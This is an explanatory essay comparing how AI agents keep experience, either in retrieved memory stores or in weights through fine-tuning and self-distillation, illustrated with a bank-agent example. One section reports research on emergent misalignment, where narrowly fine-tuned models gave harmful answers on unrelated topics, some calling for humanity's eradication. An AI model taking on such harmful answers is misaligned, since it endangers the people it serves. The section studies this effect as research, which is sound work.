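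Two smaller tests suggest that errors are only part of the explanation. Qwen attempted 30 tasks in a simulated set of phone apps and solved 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task. In the other test, on shopping, GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before it was stored, which raised the rule-storing agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers permanently added the approved rules to the fresh-rules agent, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. If GPT-5.5's checks were reasonably accurate, even correct rules can do harm, perhaps because they suit a different task or draw attention away from better guidance.

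### Labelled failures and stronger models

Most of these failures came from showing a model a bad attempt as though it were a good example. A defender of stored experience can reply that a capable model will make good use of a failed attempt if it is clearly marked as failed. For instance, the banking agent that was told only whether it had succeeded still improved over four rounds.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In this system, a language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. On a set of web-shopping tasks, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Adding failures to two older systems designed to store only successes raised one's success rate from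 40.6% to 41.7% and lowered the other's from 44.4% to 42.2%.

The failures were therefore more useful when the system turned them into warnings, but the extra 3.2 points amount to only about six tasks, and most of the improvement over no memory came from successes. The benefit may also be unreliable, since ReasoningBank lowered the success rate when Ye and colleagues tested it on tasks in a shuffled order.

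The labels didn't have to be perfect. The judge agreed with the true outcome 72.7% of the time, and simulated judges with 70% to 90% accuracy led to similar success rates. This worked much better than having a language model judge which records to delete, possibly because a misjudged attempt that is still in the records can contain a sensible lesson.

Stronger models seem to cope better with bad records, judging by which buttons the larger Gemma 2 model chose and by how Qwen and Gemma improved with ExpeL on household tasks. But ExpeL also lowered Gemma's success rate on shopping tasks from 43.3% to 38.6%, so stored rules can help a model on one kind of task and hurt it on another.

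Neither a failure label nor a penalty specifies what the agent should have done. Suppose the bank's model assigned 60% probability to filing the ordinary form alone, 30% to refusing the refund and 10% to filing both forms. One policy-gradient step on the three logits, with a reward of −1 for filing the ordinary form alone, changes these to about 44%, 44% and 12%. Most of the lost probability goes to refusing the refund because that was already the more likely alternative. A record that includes the need for the second form can directly raise the probability of filing both forms, if the model follows it.

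## How far the same experience generalises from context and from weights

If a bank's agent learns from a record that refunds above $500 need a second form, it should also be able to say what that form is for. Answering that question uses the same fact in reverse. With the record in its context, the agent can read the answer from it. A model fine-tuned on the record might file the form correctly and still get the question wrong. A fair comparison of context and fine-tuning gives both the same information, then sets a task that the information covers only indirectly.

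### Invented facts, in the context and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They invented the facts so that the model couldn't know them. In the simplest set, each of 100 sentences compares two made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and appears in ten training examples with different opening words. The model must then say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. A second set has 69 examples with two premises each, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model has to pick the correct conclusion from six statements, in this case "All troff are yomp".

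For a richer test, they took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". They also reused fictional celebrities from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues. For one group of celebrities, the training sentences always give the name before the description. In the test, the model sees the description and has to choose the name from four options.

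One copy of the model was trained on these texts, while the other kept its original weights and received the training set as input. For the largest sets, the second copy received only one document in eight, because the documents overlapped and longer inputs made it less accurate.

On the celebrity questions, the model with the texts in its context was almost always right. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Its training had also included a second group of celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and it chose names it had seen in that position, regardless of what the description said.

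The other results were less one-sided. Context beat fine-tuning by a smaller margin on the nonsense comparisons and by a large one on the syllogisms, where fine-tuning still did better than chance. On the nonsense articles, context was moderately better overall but hardly helped with categories that the texts gave only one fact about. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right on these articles, perhaps because related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. For example, a model that has read that eagles have wings can associate eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles".

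The advantage of context also depends on how well a model uses its input. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the texts in context than after fine-tuning. All the models were from one family, and none was a reasoning model.

Fine-tuning improved a great deal when Lampinen and colleagues had a model work out the consequences of the training texts in context, then added those consequences to the training data. They used one prompt to get rephrasings and reversals of each sentence, and another to give the model the whole dataset and ask what followed from one document combined with the rest. Training on the additions brought fine-tuning close to the in-context score on the celebrity test, and often above it on the others.

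The additions contained no new facts, so ordinary fine-tuning had failed to use information already in the training data. The bank could do the same by adding "the second form is for refunds above $500" to its training data. But someone has to anticipate which inferences will matter. The prompt for single sentences included examples of reversals, and several of the tests required reversals.

### Information that training never required

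Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, studied what happens when nobody has anticipated the question. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments on rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they returned hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the one they needed.

The equivalent test for a language model used 4,096 codebooks, each a table that replaces 40 symbols with others. Each training document showed a codebook's table, a message encoded with it, or both. For some codebooks, certain entries appeared in the table but were never used in a message. After training, a transformer could recite those entries from its weights, and it could encode with them when the table was in its input. Without the table, it scored close to zero on messages that needed them.

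The researchers then trained models with retrieval. Before each task, a program placed at least one relevant training document in the input, usually with irrelevant ones. These models encoded the messages well and also solved a similar test with reversed relations. Irrelevant documents alone gave no substantial benefit, so longer inputs don't explain the gain. In mazes, agents had to find objects that they had often passed but never been asked to find. Retrieval helped here too, though the agents still failed often.

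This is good evidence that retrieving old episodes can let a model use information that training left unusable, but the conditions were favourable. The program always found a relevant record, while real retrievers sometimes fail to. The models were also small and had been trained with retrieved documents, whereas the bank's frozen model gets no such training. When the training documents lacked examples of using one part of a document to complete another, models with retrieval scored only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks. As in the urn experiments, how well a model used its context depended on its earlier training.

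The results are a reason for the bank to keep the original conversations even after training on them. The bank would have to choose the extra inferences before training, but it can search the conversations when an unexpected question arrives.

### More of the same kind of task

Fine-tuning does better when the test resembles the training data. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages whose grammars generate strings of symbols. One rule turns a placeholder into either "9 8 7" or "8 7". Each model received the same strings either as training data or as a list in its input, with no instructions.

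To compare the two routes, the researchers tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with a single error. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random valid string above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With enough training strings, such as 512, fine-tuning raised every model above 0.99. In context, with up to 32 strings, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. These figures exaggerate the gap because fine-tuning used more strings. With equal numbers, fine-tuning still scored higher for most models, but Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B scored nearly as well in context.

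The advantage disappeared on languages with one to five changed grammar rules. Learning from context and learning by parameter update did about equally well on these, and both did well only on the language with a single change. Learning from context was more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and it suffered most when the strings consisted of tokens that were rare in the model's original training data.

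These results are compatible with the failed reversals. Training directly lowers the loss on strings like those in the training data, such as new strings from the same language, but not on reversed facts. Ghosh and colleagues also used different models, with at most 13 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. The tie on changed grammars is not a general rule. On a standard set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, fine-tuning did better even on the unfamiliar test set, although Ghosh and colleagues suspect that some models had seen those questions before.

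A bank with thousands of routine refund conversations may therefore benefit from training a model on them. Good results on routine refunds would be only weak evidence of how the model would handle a question unlike any in those conversations.

### Reflections held in parameters

Xu and colleagues cite *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as the most direct evidence that storing experience in weights works better than storing it outside them. In ParamMem, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trains on descriptions of likely mistakes, then writes warnings for the frozen model that does the task, much as SEAM writes advice. The competing system, DoT-bank, retrieves earlier attempts at similar problems. Both systems also let the frozen model reflect on its failures and try again.

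With Llama-3.1-8B as the frozen model, the scores were as follows.

| Test | No memory | Retrieved attempts | Trained module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.6% | 64.8% | 67.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.2% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions over several texts) | 57.7% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (same type) | 40.3% | 80.3% | 88.7% |

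The module scored higher than retrieval in four of the five comparisons, but the two systems hadn't learned from the same experience. For programming, the module was trained on more than 8,000 problems with mistakes described by GPT-4o-mini, while the retrieval store held attempts from problems the agent had solved. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the training data itself, the module's score fell to 78.0% on HumanEval, slightly below retrieval, and to 76.3% on HotpotQA, still above retrieval. On MATH, retrieval scored 5 points higher than the module, and a system with both scored 75.5%, higher than either alone.

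Xu and colleagues also say that the module's lead grew on question types held out from training. Yao and colleagues' comparisons don't separate familiar types from new ones, so they can't support this claim. The SEAM experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence because it matched the experience across methods. In that experiment, neither the store nor training the solving model did better on both hard and easy problems.

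### The argument from counting pairs

Xu and colleagues' theorem about new combinations rests on counting pairs of concepts. Suppose a field has k concepts, which form N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and some rule determines the right answer for each pair. At the bank, the concepts might be features of a request, such as a large refund, a business account or a foreign currency, and the answer would be the forms to file.

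The store holds the answers for n of the pairs. The proof generously assumes that the agent always gets these right. For the other pairs, it assumes that the frozen model is right on at most a share α, whatever it retrieves and however it reasons. Accuracy over all pairs is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) × α

To reach a target accuracy T above α, the store must therefore satisfy

n ≥ N × (T − α) / (1 − α)

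With 20 concepts, there are 190 pairs. If α is 0.6 and the target is 0.9, the store must hold 0.3/0.4, or three quarters, of them, which means at least 143 pairs. If requests arrive at random and every pair is equally common, the agent will need about 264 requests on average to see 143 different pairs.

| α | Share of pairs to store for 90% accuracy | With 20 concepts | With 200 concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
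| 0 | 90% | 171 | 17,910 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 143 | 14,925 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 95 | 9,950 |
| 0.85 | 33% | 64 | 6,634 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

For a learner that changes its parameters, the theorem uses a standard result from statistics. If the rule belongs to a known family with complexity d, a suitable learner needs a number of examples of order

(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β)) / δ

where δ is the allowed error and β is the allowed chance of missing the target. This number depends on how complicated the family is and not on how many pairs exist. For a simple rule and a large number of concepts, the learner therefore needs far fewer examples than the store does.

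In the paper's arithmetic example, each concept has a number, and the answer for concepts a and b is the remainder when a × b + c is divided by a prime, where c is an unknown constant. If the prime is 101 and c is 25, concepts 7 and 9 give 63 + 25 = 88. A learner can subtract 63 from this one answer to find c, then calculate the answer for every other pair.

That learner starts with the formula and lacks only c. A frozen model with the formula and one answer in its context can do the same subtraction, and with a tool for running code it should get practically every pair right. The example therefore separates the two routes only if the trained learner is given the form of the rule and the frozen model isn't. The theorem proves that a suitable learner exists, but not that fine-tuning a language model is one, and the failed reversals are a reason to doubt that it is.

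### How much the theorem adds

The lower bound follows almost directly from the assumption that α caps accuracy on new pairs. Under that cap, the agent can raise its average only by storing more answers, and the formula gives the number needed. Even at 143 pairs, the agent is no better at new combinations than before. The bound disappears when α reaches the target, as Xu and colleagues point out, so the argument depends on the value of α.

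α is also unlikely to stay constant while the store fills up, since more examples give the model more from which to infer the rule. If α has risen to 0.85 by the time the store holds 64 pairs, the agent can already be at 90%. Real requests also aren't spread evenly. If 50 common pairs account for 80% of the bank's requests, storing those 50 gives an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, even with α still at 0.6.

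Theory doesn't guarantee a low α in general. If the answers are arbitrary, with four equally likely possibilities for each pair, α is 0.25, but training can't beat 25% on new pairs either, because the known answers contain no information about the others. For rules with some structure, Xu and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their argument. A model may predict well without being able to identify the true rule, because the candidate rules agree on nearly every pair.

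Experiments suggest that α depends heavily on a model's original training. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a wave-shaped function from points in their input. One model trained only on single waves, and another also trained on the sum of two particular waves. With more than 30 points in the input, the first model's average squared error on sums of waves was 0.049 and the second's was 0.0015, even though the second had not seen most of those sums in training. The researchers found the same pattern when they started from LLaMA-3.

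Lampinen's first study included a preliminary test that is closer to the theorem. The researchers invented a procedure for transforming formulas (for example, "sin" becomes "meep") and held out certain combinations of functions. Models performed very similarly on held-out and familiar combinations. With few examples, putting them in context usually worked better than fine-tuning on them, but only fine-tuning kept improving as examples were added. The scoring measured overlap with the right answer, so it doesn't give a value for α, but the results show no sign that new combinations were the main difficulty.

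### When training spreads too far

Fine-tuning can also cause unintended changes in behaviour on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour outside the training domain that is caused by fine-tuning and not explained by a loss of ability.

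Narrow fine-tuning can produce high rates of misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance or sports, using 168 prompts from other domains and eight answers per prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's misaligned rate from 0.0% to 40.7%.

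Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and, for 12 of the datasets, also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase. Models with similar overall rates could still differ in what they did wrong, such as in how often they deceived or discriminated.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It reports that both have more than 200 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama unless the training data or scoring explains the difference. It also reports that stopping the training early usually avoided the effect while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the intended task. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect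 but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset.

The effects of narrow training also spread unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the model's internal activity on a question before training helped to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), earlier work found that describing the unwanted trait in training prompts can reduce its appearance elsewhere.

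Fine-tuning can fail to teach a model the reverse of a fact, yet change its answers on unrelated subjects. One of several competing explanations that Domingues and colleagues discuss is that the training strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model. A persona can affect any answer, whereas reversing a fact requires a specific connection that the training never used.

If the same harmful examples were kept in a store, they could affect only the calls that retrieved them, but within such a call they might still affect answers to unrelated questions. A model that reads ten pieces of reckless medical advice could infer that the text has a reckless author and then give reckless advice about money. We can't tell from the fine-tuning rates how often that would happen. A matched test would put the same examples in the context of the original model, ask the same unrelated questions,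 and use good answers to the same prompts as a control.

The bank would also need to know how often its retriever returns such records for unrelated requests. If the records made 20% of answers harmful when retrieved, but were retrieved for 1% of unrelated requests, they would make 0.2% of the answers to those requests harmful. If the retriever returned every record for every request, the figure would be 20%.

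### A deciding test for one domain

Xu and colleagues propose a test on new combinations that would compare four agents built on the same model. One retrieves raw records, one retrieves rules summarised from them, one trains on the experience, and one both retrieves and trains. The researchers would give all four the same examples and match their training and running costs, delay and storage. If a frozen agent consistently does as well as the trained ones on new combinations, they accept that their claim about performance is false in that domain. They have not run this experiment on a frontier model.

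The bank could run a version of this experiment with its 190 pairs, giving every agent the same 95 as experience and holding out the other 95. The training arm should include inferences worked out in context, since plain fine-tuning would be too weak a baseline. If a frozen agent got 92 of the held-out pairs right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 91% to 99%, entirely above the 90% target, though the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the pairs share concepts. Such a result would mean that retrieval is sufficient for this job and that the theorem's bound doesn't apply.

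If the frozen agents stayed near 60% while the trained one passed 90%, the bank would have good reason to train. If all of them stayed near 60%, the more likely problem would be that the 95 pairs don't reveal the rule. The bank should also test every agent on unrelated requests before and after the experience, because a trained model that handles the new pairs well may have become worse at something else. The bank would have to repeat the test for each new base model, since α depends on both the model and the bank's rules.

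## What remains after many tasks, and when the records are removed

The 190-pair test gives every agent a single batch of experience, but the bank's agent would keep working. It might spend January mostly on refunds and February on cards, and in March the bank might stop requiring the second form. The agent would have to keep what it learned in January through a month of other work, then drop part of it when the policy changed.

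### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight ways of carrying experience from one stage of work to the next. Apart from one agent in the last experiment, every method starts from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with its reasoning mode off.

| Method | What experience changes |
| --- | --- |
| GEPA | A system prompt, which a language model keeps rewriting and testing |
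| ACE | A playbook of written advice, edited a little at a time |
| SFT | All the weights, through ordinary supervised fine-tuning |
| SDFT | All the weights, with a pull towards the model's own earlier outputs |
| GRPO | All the weights, through reinforcement learning |
| SDPO | All the weights, using pairs of the model's own better and worse answers |
| Cartridges | A small block of trained numbers placed ahead of the input |
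| In-place TTT | Some layers, which adjust to each input and then reset |

In the first experiment, the model practised on three unrelated subjects in stages: 500 examples of choosing software tools, then 500 questions about company finances, then 500 about biology. GEPA's score on the finance questions rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, but it lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. Cartridges and In-place TTT did not improve steadily.

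Some of GEPA's collapse may have come from answer formatting. Each task required its own format, and a right answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could ruin the finance score without any loss of ability. The drop in score is also easy to reverse, because the model's weights never changed and anyone who had saved the finance prompt could load it again for finance questions.

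The second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. It had three stages with 500 changed facts each, and the tests covered 50 changed and 50 unchanged facts. GEPA learned the most, scoring 0.24 out of 1 on the changed facts of the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best of the methods that train the weights, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model without a matching loss on unchanged facts.

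With 50 facts, GEPA's loss amounts to three of them and SDFT's to seven or eight. The researchers also built a cleaner version of the test, without edits that only reformatted an entry and with partial credit for near misses. On that version, SDFT's score on the unchanged facts stayed flat, but it didn't learn the changed facts either. I'd be wary of reading the drop to 0.15 as real forgetting, since noisy data and coarse scoring could explain much of it.

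The third experiment had a very weak signal. The model studied companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Before training, it was right about half the time. On later years, SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62%, while the accuracy of GEPA, ACE and GRPO fell. But each year had only 50 test reports. If only one year was left to test, 62% would be 31 correct predictions, and guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

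In the last experiment, agents carried out chains of steps in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Both a playbook and fine-tuning helped at every chain length. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model had failed every chain longer than one step, but after fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. We can't tell from these gains which route is better, because both the models and the experience differed.

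Forgetting occurred in methods that change the prompt as well as in those that change the weights, so keeping a model frozen doesn't prevent it. The researchers limit their claims to this one model with reasoning off, and they don't present the results as a ranking of methods. The results are also limited for anyone running a store, because none of the eight methods retrieves different records for different tasks. GEPA and ACE put the same text in front of every request, like a store whose retriever returns everything.

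### Interference in a growing store

A retriever should help, since it can keep biology notes out of a finance question, but it doesn't remove the problem. Hu and colleagues' household robot did worse at one job after storing transcripts of an easier one. They point out that although nothing can overwrite a frozen model's weights, old and new records still compete for limited space in its input. A transcript about putting a bowl on the fridge looks like a good match for a request to put a clean bowl there, but it omits the cleaning step.

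The same pattern appeared in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where an agent follows written instructions. Practice at opening doors and picking things up lowered later success at finding objects by 7.5 points when the store held transcripts, and raised it by 9.0 points when the store held general lessons in one bundle per task. When the researchers stored each lesson separately, the gain in finding objects grew to 15.0 points, but success on the earlier tasks fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, below the 70% scored by an agent with no store.

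All the old lessons were still in the store, but finding objects had added hundreds of almost identical notes about searching a grid. Searches about doors now also returned these notes, a problem Hu and colleagues call dilution.

The 15-point gain, from 32.0% to 47.0%, still left the agent below the 49% scored by an agent without a store. Bundled lessons produced a smaller gain but a higher final score, from 46.0% to 55.0%. The study has two runs per condition and one pair of jobs in each environment, so it shows how a store can fail but not how often.

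An agent may also never see the right rule even though the store contains it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries, chosen before it saw the task. The agent received the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when the store contained it.

One remedy is for the model to go back over its notes, organising them and correcting mistakes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) calls this process "dreaming". It doesn't change the weights. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, gives an example from the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had written down the wrong location for a building and went round in circles until an offline review compared the note with the original log and corrected it. This correction would have been impossible if the system had kept only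 the notes.

Organising the notes can help with search too. On 25 questions about company documents, Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the marking criteria with a linked wiki and search, and 53% with search alone, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). The wiki did not clearly help on a task that a single document could mostly answer, and writing and maintaining it takes extra computation.

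### Training a model to do without its context

The other remedy is to move experience from the store into the weights, where it takes up no room in the input. A static patch attempts this by matching the vectors inside a layer. Context distillation trains the model until its outputs without the context match the original model's outputs with the context, but doesn't require the internal vectors to match.

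Researchers call the original model, with the record c in its input, the teacher. The student is the model in training, which doesn't see c. They measure the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for output distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

This is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Training looks for the θ' that makes the average divergence over a set of queries Q as small as possible:

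L(θ') = E[KL(p_θ(· | x, c) ‖ p_θ'(· | x))], with x drawn from Q

With the refund record in its input, the teacher files both forms with probability 0.85. The student starts at 0.05, so the divergence is 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.05) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.95), or about 2.13. If training raises the student's probability to 0.80, the divergence drops to about 0.008. The teacher's probabilities are the target, so nobody has to supply the right answer, but the student also copies the teacher's mistakes, including those caused by a wrong record.

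For the student to replace a whole store, the teacher should condition on whatever the retriever picks for each query, R(x, M), instead of a fixed c. The teacher then answers a query about cards without the refund record in its context, and the student learns not to apply the refund rule to such queries.

The loss covers only the queries in Q, so a loss of zero means that the student matches the teacher on every query with nonzero probability under Q, but doesn't constrain the student on other queries. If Q contains only refunds, two students could both reach zero loss even if one learned to file a second form only for refunds above $500 and the other learned to file it for any request above $500, including a transfer between accounts.

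We can say more when the bank's real requests are of the same kinds as those in Q but come in different proportions. Write D for the distribution of real requests, and suppose that no request is more than k times as common in D as in Q. Then

mean KL over D ≤ k × mean KL over Q

because each query's divergence counts at most k times as much as before. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, turns this into a limit on the average total variation distance between teacher and student, which is at most the square root of half the mean KL.

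If the mean KL on fresh queries from Q is 0.02, the average distance is at most 0.10. If card requests make up 1% of Q but 20% of the bank's real work, with the mix within each group unchanged, then k is 20 and the limit rises to about 0.45. If a kind of request in the real work never appears in Q, no finite k exists, so there is no limit. The student may still behave sensibly on such requests, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

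### What recent methods lose

*Cartridges* (2025) uses this objective to compress long texts. The student is the same model with a trainable cache, a block of numbers that replaces the vectors the model would have computed from the text. This cache, called a cartridge, is a kind of prefix, so it has the limits that Petrov and colleagues found for prefixes. The training queries are synthetic. With the same amount of synthetic data, the distillation objective improved accuracy by 3.7 points on LongHealth, a set of questions about long medical records.

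Cartridges had little effect in the eight-method comparison, where the model wrote 8,192 practice conversations at each stage and the cache was the size of a 2,048-token text. On changed facts, they averaged 0.8 points below the untrained model. Their accuracy was steadier on the annual reports, staying between about 55% and 58%.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much a model loses when the text is taken away. They introduced SDFT, which the eight-method comparison later adapted by using the previous stage's model as the teacher. They used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for Qwen2.5-7B to have seen in training. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

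| Condition | All details correct | Indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Original model with the right article in its input | 91% | 100% |
| Self-distillation, no article | 89% | 98% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers, no article | 80% | 80% |
| Further training on the articles, no article | 9% | 7% |

Moving the articles into the weights lowered the score by only 2 points, from 91% to 89%. The student might even outperform a real store, because the 91% assumes a retriever that always finds the right article. The original model answered none of the questions correctly without the articles, so a store whose retriever found the right article less than about 98% of the time would score below 89%. The student also passes the withheld-record test that the model-only view relies on, since its unassisted score rose from 0% to 89%.

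In SDFT the student writes its own answer, and training compares its probabilities with the teacher's at each token. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shows it only finished answers written by others. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn, the model kept the earlier skills with SDFT but rapidly lost them with ordinary fine-tuning. They report that SDFT still caused some loss of older abilities.

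SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from its context. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points better with a 14-billion-parameter one. Because the parameter update relies on conditioning for its targets, it is odd to treat the two as rivals.

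Students sometimes also picked up the teacher's habits, opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left noisy ones, such as user conversations, to future work. This is a more serious limitation for a bank, which is full of the agent's own attempts, some of which are wrong.

*iSDFT* (2026) criticizes SDFT for training the student to match the teacher fully at every token, as though the teacher were the complete solution. It proposes a target with an adjustable amount of information from the teacher. SDFT is the special case where the target is the teacher itself. Using less of the teacher's information should limit the damage from a bad record but also slow learning from a good one.

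Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) presents a different approach. It builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which treats a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method. Some layers update often and hold recent experience, while others update rarely. Before a fast layer overwrites its contents, the system adds a few new weights to a slower layer and trains only those weights, so that the model after the overwrite behaves like the model before it. The teacher is an earlier state of the network, and the experience being transferred is already in weights instead of text.

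In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice material based on new text, and reinforcement learning rewards material that improves the model's performance after it trains on that material. This stage has little in common with Anthropic's procedure, which is also called dreaming.

Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about passages that were no longer in its input.

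| Method | One passage | 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also writes its own training material | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep method without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain came from the practice material, since removing dreaming lowered the score by 13 points on single passages. This fits the result of Lampinen and colleagues, who improved fine-tuning by adding the consequences of the training texts. The comparison doesn't include the original model with the passage in its input, so it can't show how much was lost by moving the passage into the weights.

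In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang one after the other. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained, while the version with three stages of consolidation scored nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. With either Cartridges or ordinary fine-tuning, performance on at least one language dropped sharply.

Consolidation trains only the new weights, which leaves the older ones unchanged but increases the number of active weights. Behrouz and colleagues suggest reserving the extra weights in advance and switching them on as needed. An agent that ran for years could use up the reserve and would then have to choose what to overwrite.

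### Records and weights compared

| | Experience in a store | Experience in the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting one rule | Delete the record and any others that repeat it | Restore an older copy and lose later training, or try to train the rule away |
| Inspection | Staff can read the records | Staff can test behaviour but can't read the rule |
| Cost per call | Extra text to find and process | None for ordinary fine-tuning |
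| Forgetting | New records crowd old ones out of the search results | New training alters weights that old tasks depend on |

Deletion matters most when a record contains something the bank has no right to keep, such as a customer's medical reason for a refund. Anthropic lets developers redact content from the history of its memory files, but redaction can't undo training on the record. If the bank trained a separate adapter or cartridge, it could unload the whole thing but couldn't remove just one customer's details.

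Whether distillation costs less than retrieval depends on how long the rules stay the same. Suppose retrieved records add 2,000 tokens to every call, and one round of distillation costs as much as processing a billion input tokens. Distillation then breaks even after 500,000 calls. At 50,000 calls a month, that takes ten months, and the bank may well change its policy before then.

A distilled rule can do the most harm when a policy changes. Suppose the bank abolishes the second form in March and adds a record of the change. The retriever finds this record 90% of the time, and when it does, the record lowers the odds of filing both forms by the factor of 108 from the earlier refund example. A frozen model with a store starts with a 0.05 chance of filing both forms, and with the new record available it does so wrongly about 0.5% of the time. A student that learned the old rule starts at 0.85.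 The new record lowers this to 0.05, but the chance remains 0.85 whenever the retriever misses the record, so the student files an unnecessary form about 13% of the time.

### The case for using both

These weaknesses differ enough that a store and training can each make up for what the other lacks. Staff can add a correction to the store the same afternoon, and they can read, edit or delete it. A trained model applies a rule it has learned even when the search fails. The self-distillation results make the regular training step that Xu and colleagues want look more practical than it did when ordinary fine-tuning was the main option.

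The bank could start by putting every new lesson in the store. It would train only on rules that apply to many requests, that staff have checked and that rarely change, such as how to confirm a customer's identity. Dollar thresholds, personal details and recent exceptions would stay in the store. The training queries should include plenty of requests where the rule doesn't apply, since nothing else trains the student not to use it there.

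After training, the bank could compare its agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, a test Lorica recommends for any agent with a memory. If the two do equally well on identity checks, those records no longer need to appear in everyday searches. The bank should still archive the original conversations, since it may need them to correct a mistaken lesson.

In the ParamMem experiments, a system with both retrieval and a trained module did better on competition maths than either did alone, which is some direct evidence that the combination helps. But that is only one benchmark, and none of these studies ran an agent for months to compare a store alone, training alone and both together. Training would add little yet to a bank whose forty rules fit comfortably in the input. The case for training gets stronger as the store grows, because dilution gets worse and each call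 carries more text.
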